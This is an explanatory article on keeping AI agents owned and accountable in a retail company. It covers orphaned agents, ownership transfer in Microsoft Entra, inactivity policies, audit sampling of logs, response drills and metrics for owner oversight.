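| The retailer retires the agent | The end date, the reason and the location of its logs | Withdrawal of its last credential |

If Roth gives refund-eu a tool for cancelling orders, Vogel answers for a risk she never accepted, so she should have to accept the agent again. Changes by the model's supplier are harder to catch because they don't pass through the retailer's release system. Checking daily that the model named in the agent's own records matches the one in the register would catch most of them.

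### How agents lose their owners

An orphaned agent is one that can still act even though its recorded owner has left, moved or never existed. Giving agents their own identities makes orphaning more likely. An agent that runs on an employee's login usually stops when the company closes that employee's account. Refund-eu has its own certificate, so it would keep paying refunds after both Vogel and Roth had left.

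An owner who changes jobs within the company is harder to spot than one who leaves. If Vogel transfers to marketing, her account stays active, so a search for deactivated owners misses her agents. Other agents never had a real owner, because they were created before the register or because their creator became the owner by default.

People also leave agents partly retired. Rencore checks for cases where someone has disabled an agent's user account, including its mailbox and Teams presence, but left its identity enabled. The agent appears to be gone to colleagues, but it can still get tokens and use its permissions. Microsoft's *Configure and Apply Agent Lifecycle Management* warns that the number of agents only grows without rules for retirement, because people create agents and rarely remove them.

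### Transfer, suspend or delete

When an owner leaves, the company can pass the agent to the owner's manager, suspend it after a grace period, or delete it.

| Choice | Advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer to the manager | The agent keeps working, and someone still employed answers for it | The manager may not understand the agent or know about the transfer |
| Suspend after a grace period | No agent runs for long without an owner | Work that people depend on stops, and nobody watches the agent until then |
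| Delete | Nobody can misuse the agent's credentials | The company may lose a configuration or records it needs later |

Microsoft says that when a sponsor leaves the organisation, Entra transfers their agents to their manager. Help Net Security's *Microsoft Entra pushes passkeys, tightens identity security* (2026) lists the feature among those that became generally available around the start of June.

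By default, however, nobody tells the manager. Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* calls this "orphaned accountability", because the person Entra has on file doesn't know they are responsible. Companies can add a workflow that emails the manager and the other sponsors. According to Microsoft, the workflow can also transfer agents when a sponsor only changes roles. The transfer task requires the departing sponsor to have a manager on record, and the contractor who became the sponsor of 60 agents may not have one.

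The transfer also replaces only the business owner. If Roth leaves, the retailer has to find another developer itself.

Even a manager who gets the email may accept an agent she doesn't understand. Suppose Vogel leaves and her manager, Petra Stein, inherits 40 agents. Stein accepts all 40 because refusing might stop the refunds. When refund-eu starts paying 190 euros for 19-euro items, she can disable it, but she doesn't know whether 190 euros is unusual. In one respect, listing her as the owner is worse than leaving the field empty, because an empty field at least shows that something is missing.

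The retailer can reduce this risk by treating Stein as a caretaker until she has shown that she understands the agent. For refund-eu, the rules might be:

1. Vogel proposes a successor before her last day and takes that person through a recent violation.
2. If there is no successor by then, Stein becomes caretaker for 14 days, and the limit for refunds without approval drops from 200 to 50 euros.
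3. Stein adopts the agent, finds someone else or retires it. To adopt it, she explains in her own words what it does and what its worst likely mistake is, and disables a test copy.
4. If she hasn't decided after 14 days, the retailer suspends the agent.
5. After 90 days of suspension, the retailer saves the agent's configuration and records and deletes it.

An average agent makes 7,000 calls in 14 days, so agents that can do more damage than refund-eu should have a shorter period. The 14-day and 90-day periods are judgments. *Control 2.26*, a practitioner's guide to managing agents in Entra, similarly adds a reassignment task to Microsoft's automatic transfer and includes a way to escalate to the company's AI governance lead.

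Deletion should come last because suspension gives most of the same protection and is easy to reverse. Microsoft warns that deleting a blueprint, the template from which a company creates agents in Entra, also deletes all the agents made from it, sometimes days later. An administrator who restores the blueprint still has to restore each agent separately. The audit log lists the agents' deletion under an automatic task, so an investigator has to find the earlier entry about the blueprint to learn who started it.

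### Reconfirmation, minimum sponsors and idle agents

After a transfer in Entra, an agent keeps running even if its new sponsor does nothing. But when a company grants an agent access for a limited time, Microsoft notifies the sponsor as the end date approaches, and the agent loses the access if the sponsor doesn't respond. Time-limited access is the better default for permission to pay out money, because a sponsor who has forgotten the agent won't renew its access.

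Microsoft is extending the idea to the agents themselves. *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a page that tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation, describes policies, still in preview, that can require sponsors to reconfirm an agent periodically, set a minimum number of sponsors, and act on idle agents after a warning and a grace period. As recently as May, a Microsoft employee wrote in reply to a question on an event page by Perina (2026) that companies had to handle such reviews manually.

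Reconfirmation catches owners who have moved without telling anyone, but if it happens quarterly, a wrong name can stay on record for three months, so the personnel system should remain the main source of updates. At ten minutes an agent, someone with 40 agents also needs almost seven hours a quarter to reconfirm them, and will be tempted to confirm the list without checking it. Requiring at least two sponsors for each agent protects against one departure, though two people from the same team may both leave in one reorganisation.

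Any Entra customer can already use a simpler policy for idle agents at no charge. It notifies an agent's owners and sponsors after 60 days without activity, disables the agent after 90 and deletes it after 455 (Bradley, 2026, *Microsoft offers free clean-up for inactive Agent IDs*). Customers can't change these periods, but they can exclude particular agents and name a fallback mailbox for agents that have no owner or sponsor. The policy is in preview, and Microsoft doesn't recommend preview features for production use, but Bradley recommends turning it on after checking for seasonal agents.

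That check is worth doing because the policy would disable an agent every spring if the retailer used it only for stocktaking each January. The policy wouldn't delete the agent, because the next January comes before day 455, but someone would have to re-enable it each year, and a sponsor can't do that.

The inactivity rule misses the most dangerous orphaned agents, which are the ones still active. Refund-eu makes hundreds of calls a day, so it would never count as idle, even if both its owners had left years ago. An attacker using an abandoned agent's credentials would presumably make it look active too. The retailer therefore needs ownership checks to catch busy agents, as well as the inactivity rule to catch unused ones.

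### Agents that exist for only a minute

Refund-eu might create a helper agent to translate one customer's letter and shut the helper down 40 seconds later. Nobody can accept ownership of every helper, and an investigator who arrives the next day will find nothing to examine.

Vogel and Roth can instead accept the template, and each helper made from it inherits owner number 0417. Before the login server issues a helper's credential, it should record the helper's number, the template version, the parent agent, the task and the time, so that the record exists even if the helper crashes.

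Giving every helper its own identity in Entra may not be practical. When software creates agents under its own permissions, Microsoft limits it to 250 agents per blueprint, and a deleted agent counts towards the limit until it is permanently deleted, normally 30 days later. If the retailer created a helper for each of its 40,000 daily tasks, it would reach the limit in about nine minutes. An administrator could make room by permanently deleting helpers immediately, but this would destroy details that an investigator might need. It is better to give all the translation helpers one identity and include each helper's number in its tokens and log entries, as the retailer does with the twenty copies of refund-eu.

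Agents under development can also be hard to tell apart. Microsoft says that unpublished agents in a project in Foundry, its service for building agents, share one identity, and that each gets its own only when it is published. The retailer should keep unpublished agents away from real customers and payments.

The records have to last longer than the agents. Entra shows its risk detections for up to 90 days, according to Microsoft, but a customer may dispute a refund after five months, so the retailer should keep its own copies. Storage is cheap, since 200,000 calls a day at 300 bytes per entry produce about 22 gigabytes a year. Privacy is a better reason to delete old entries, because they also record what Brandt did all day. The retailer can decide how long to keep entries by how late a complaint or legal claim may arrive. It should keep the register's entries for retired agents and templates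 just as long, so that an investigator who finds 0417 in a log can look it up.

### Tracing 60 log entries

A register can look complete and still be wrong. An auditor can check it by starting from what agents actually did:

1. Decide what counts as success. For example, within one working day, both current owners confirm that the agent is theirs, say what it does and show that they can stop it.
2. Draw 60 entries at random from the past 90 days. Take them from the payment, email and other systems where agents act, because an unregistered agent would never turn up in a sample from the register.
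3. Follow each entry to an agent, an owner number and the people behind it, both then and now.
4. Contact the current owners the way an investigator would, without help from the agent's team.
5. Record the time from opening the entry to the second owner's confirmation. Count a missing answer as a failure, and don't replace a difficult entry with an easier one.

If all 60 traces succeed, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 5%, because if 5% of all entries led to nobody, the chance of drawing 60 good ones would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. The failure rate could still be above zero, and at 5%, 10,000 of the retailer's daily calls and about six of its 118 daily flags would lead to nobody.

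| Failures in 60 traces | Observed failure rate | Highest plausible rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 5% |
| 1 | 1.7% | 8% |
| 3 | 5% | 12% |

When there are no failures, dividing 3 by the number of traces gives roughly the same limit, so the auditor would need about 300 clean traces to bring it down to 1%.

A random sample of log entries comes mostly from busy agents. An agent that makes ten calls a month has almost no chance of appearing in a sample of a quarter's 18 million entries, although it may have access to every customer's address. The auditor should therefore draw a second sample of agents from the lists of valid credentials. If she checks 60 of the 400 agents and finds no orphans, there could still be about 18 among the 400.

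She should report the slowest traces as well as the median. If half the traces take under ten minutes but one takes two days, the retailer should find out why, because an agent that pays refunds could do a lot of damage in two days.

### A drill with a harmless flag

Owners who answer an auditor's email may still miss a flag. The retailer can test this with a made-up order whose refund would go to one of its own accounts. A test customer asks refund-eu for 450 euros, and the guardrail should block the payment and notify Roth. If the guardrail lets the payment through, the money stays in the company, and the retailer has found a guardrail failure, which is more urgent than how fast Roth answers.

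The notice should look like any other until Roth accepts it, then tell him it's a drill so that he doesn't stop refunds to real customers. Haddad and the security officer on duty should know beforehand, and any automatic stop should affect only the test task. If Roth doesn't respond, the drill should continue to Hoffmann and then to the manager on duty, because their phone numbers might otherwise go untested for years.

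The retailer should record when the guardrail raised the flag, when the notice arrived, when someone accepted it and when that person wrote a first finding. A long wait before the notice arrives is a software problem, while later delays usually come from staffing. For agents that run around the clock, some drills should take place at night and at weekends.

One drill per agent per quarter comes to about six each working day, or 5% more flags than owners already receive. Many more drills might teach owners to assume that a flag is a drill. The retailer can use the results to measure how often owners and deputies answer in time, instead of guessing. If owners and deputies each miss 20% of drills, chance alone would lead both to miss the same drill 4% of the time. If both miss 10%, their absences are related, perhaps because they go to the same meetings. One owner and deputy get too few drills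 to show this, so the retailer should combine the results for all its agents.

### Four measures and how people can game them

Between audits, the retailer can follow four numbers. People can improve each one without improving anything else.

| Measure | Formula | How to game it | How to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of agents with a confirmed owner | Agents whose owners both confirmed in the past 90 days ÷ all agents able to act | Confirm without looking, or leave agents out of the register | Run the tracing test, and count agents from credential lists |
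| Median time to acknowledge | Middle value of (time accepted − time raised), with unaccepted flags counted as the slowest | Accept at once and do nothing, or let software accept | Measure the time to a first written finding |
| Share of "false positive" rulings overturned | Rulings overturned ÷ rulings re-reviewed, in a random sample | Choose a lenient second reviewer, or record doubtful flags as undecided | Add cases with known answers, and watch the share of undecided flags |
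| Repeat violations per agent | Violations with the same agent, rule and cause as one marked repaired ÷ all active agents | Weaken the guardrail, rename the agent or record a different cause | Run known violations through the guardrail, and use permanent numbers |

If the register lists 400 agents and 360 of them have confirmed owners, the share is 90%. If credential lists reveal 50 unregistered agents, the share falls to 80%. A team could raise its score by failing to register agents, so the denominator has to come from a source other than the register.

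The median doesn't show the worst cases, even when nobody cheats. If owners accept 55 of 100 flags within ten minutes and never accept the other 45, the median is still under ten minutes. The retailer should also report the share of flags that nobody accepted by the deadline.

A low share of overturned rulings can be misleading too. Of the 118 daily flags, 18 are true. If owners dismiss five of those, just under 5% of their 105 "false positive" rulings are wrong, but those five are 28% of the violations the guardrails caught. The retailer should use the re-reviews to estimate how many violations owners dismiss, and compare that with the number they confirm.

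Repeat violations are the closest measure of what the retailer cares about, but the count depends on how many violations the guardrails catch. Suppose reviewers find 18 violations a day in one quarter and 9 in the next, and repeats also fall by half. The agents may have improved, or Haddad may have loosened a rule. She can check by running the same 100 known violations through the guardrails each quarter. If the guardrails caught 90 in the first quarter and only 45 in the second, the estimated number of violations is 20 a day in both quarters (18 ÷ 0.9 and 9 ÷ 0.45), and the drop reflects weaker detection.

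### Whether ownership schemes work

Nobody has yet shown that naming owners reduces violations by agents. The second key update to the International AI Safety Report, an assessment by experts from many countries, concluded in November 2025 that it was too early to tell whether such schemes work.

A year later, companies have many more tools for managing ownership but hardly any better evidence about the results. Microsoft's documentation explains what its controls do but gives no figures for how many orphaned agents they prevent or how much faster owners respond. Microsoft's Ngozi Nwoko reports from meetings with customers in finance, retail and other industries that they can see agents appearing in their administration portals but lack accountability for them. That is a reason to try ownership schemes, although it comes from a company that sells them. The Cloud Security Alliance's surveys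 measure how many organisations record owners, not whether recording them helps. The best experimental evidence is still Meta's trial with code reviewers, who were people answering colleagues during a normal working day.

Having the correct owner's name on record probably makes it faster to find someone who can stop an agent, since the alternative is to ask around. It is much less certain whether owners also prevent violations, or fix the causes well enough that the same violations don't recur.

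The retailer could find out more by introducing its scheme in two stages. Half its teams, chosen at random, could get confirmed owners, deputies and drills now, and the other half three months later, with the same guardrails for everyone. The retailer would then compare how long agents keep running after a violation and how many violations recur in each half. At 18 confirmed violations a day, each half would have about 800 in three months. That would probably be enough to notice a fall in repeats from 20% to 15% if the violations were independent. They aren't, because one faulty agent can break the same rule fifty times, so the retailer might need to run the comparison for longer or share results with other companies running the same comparison.
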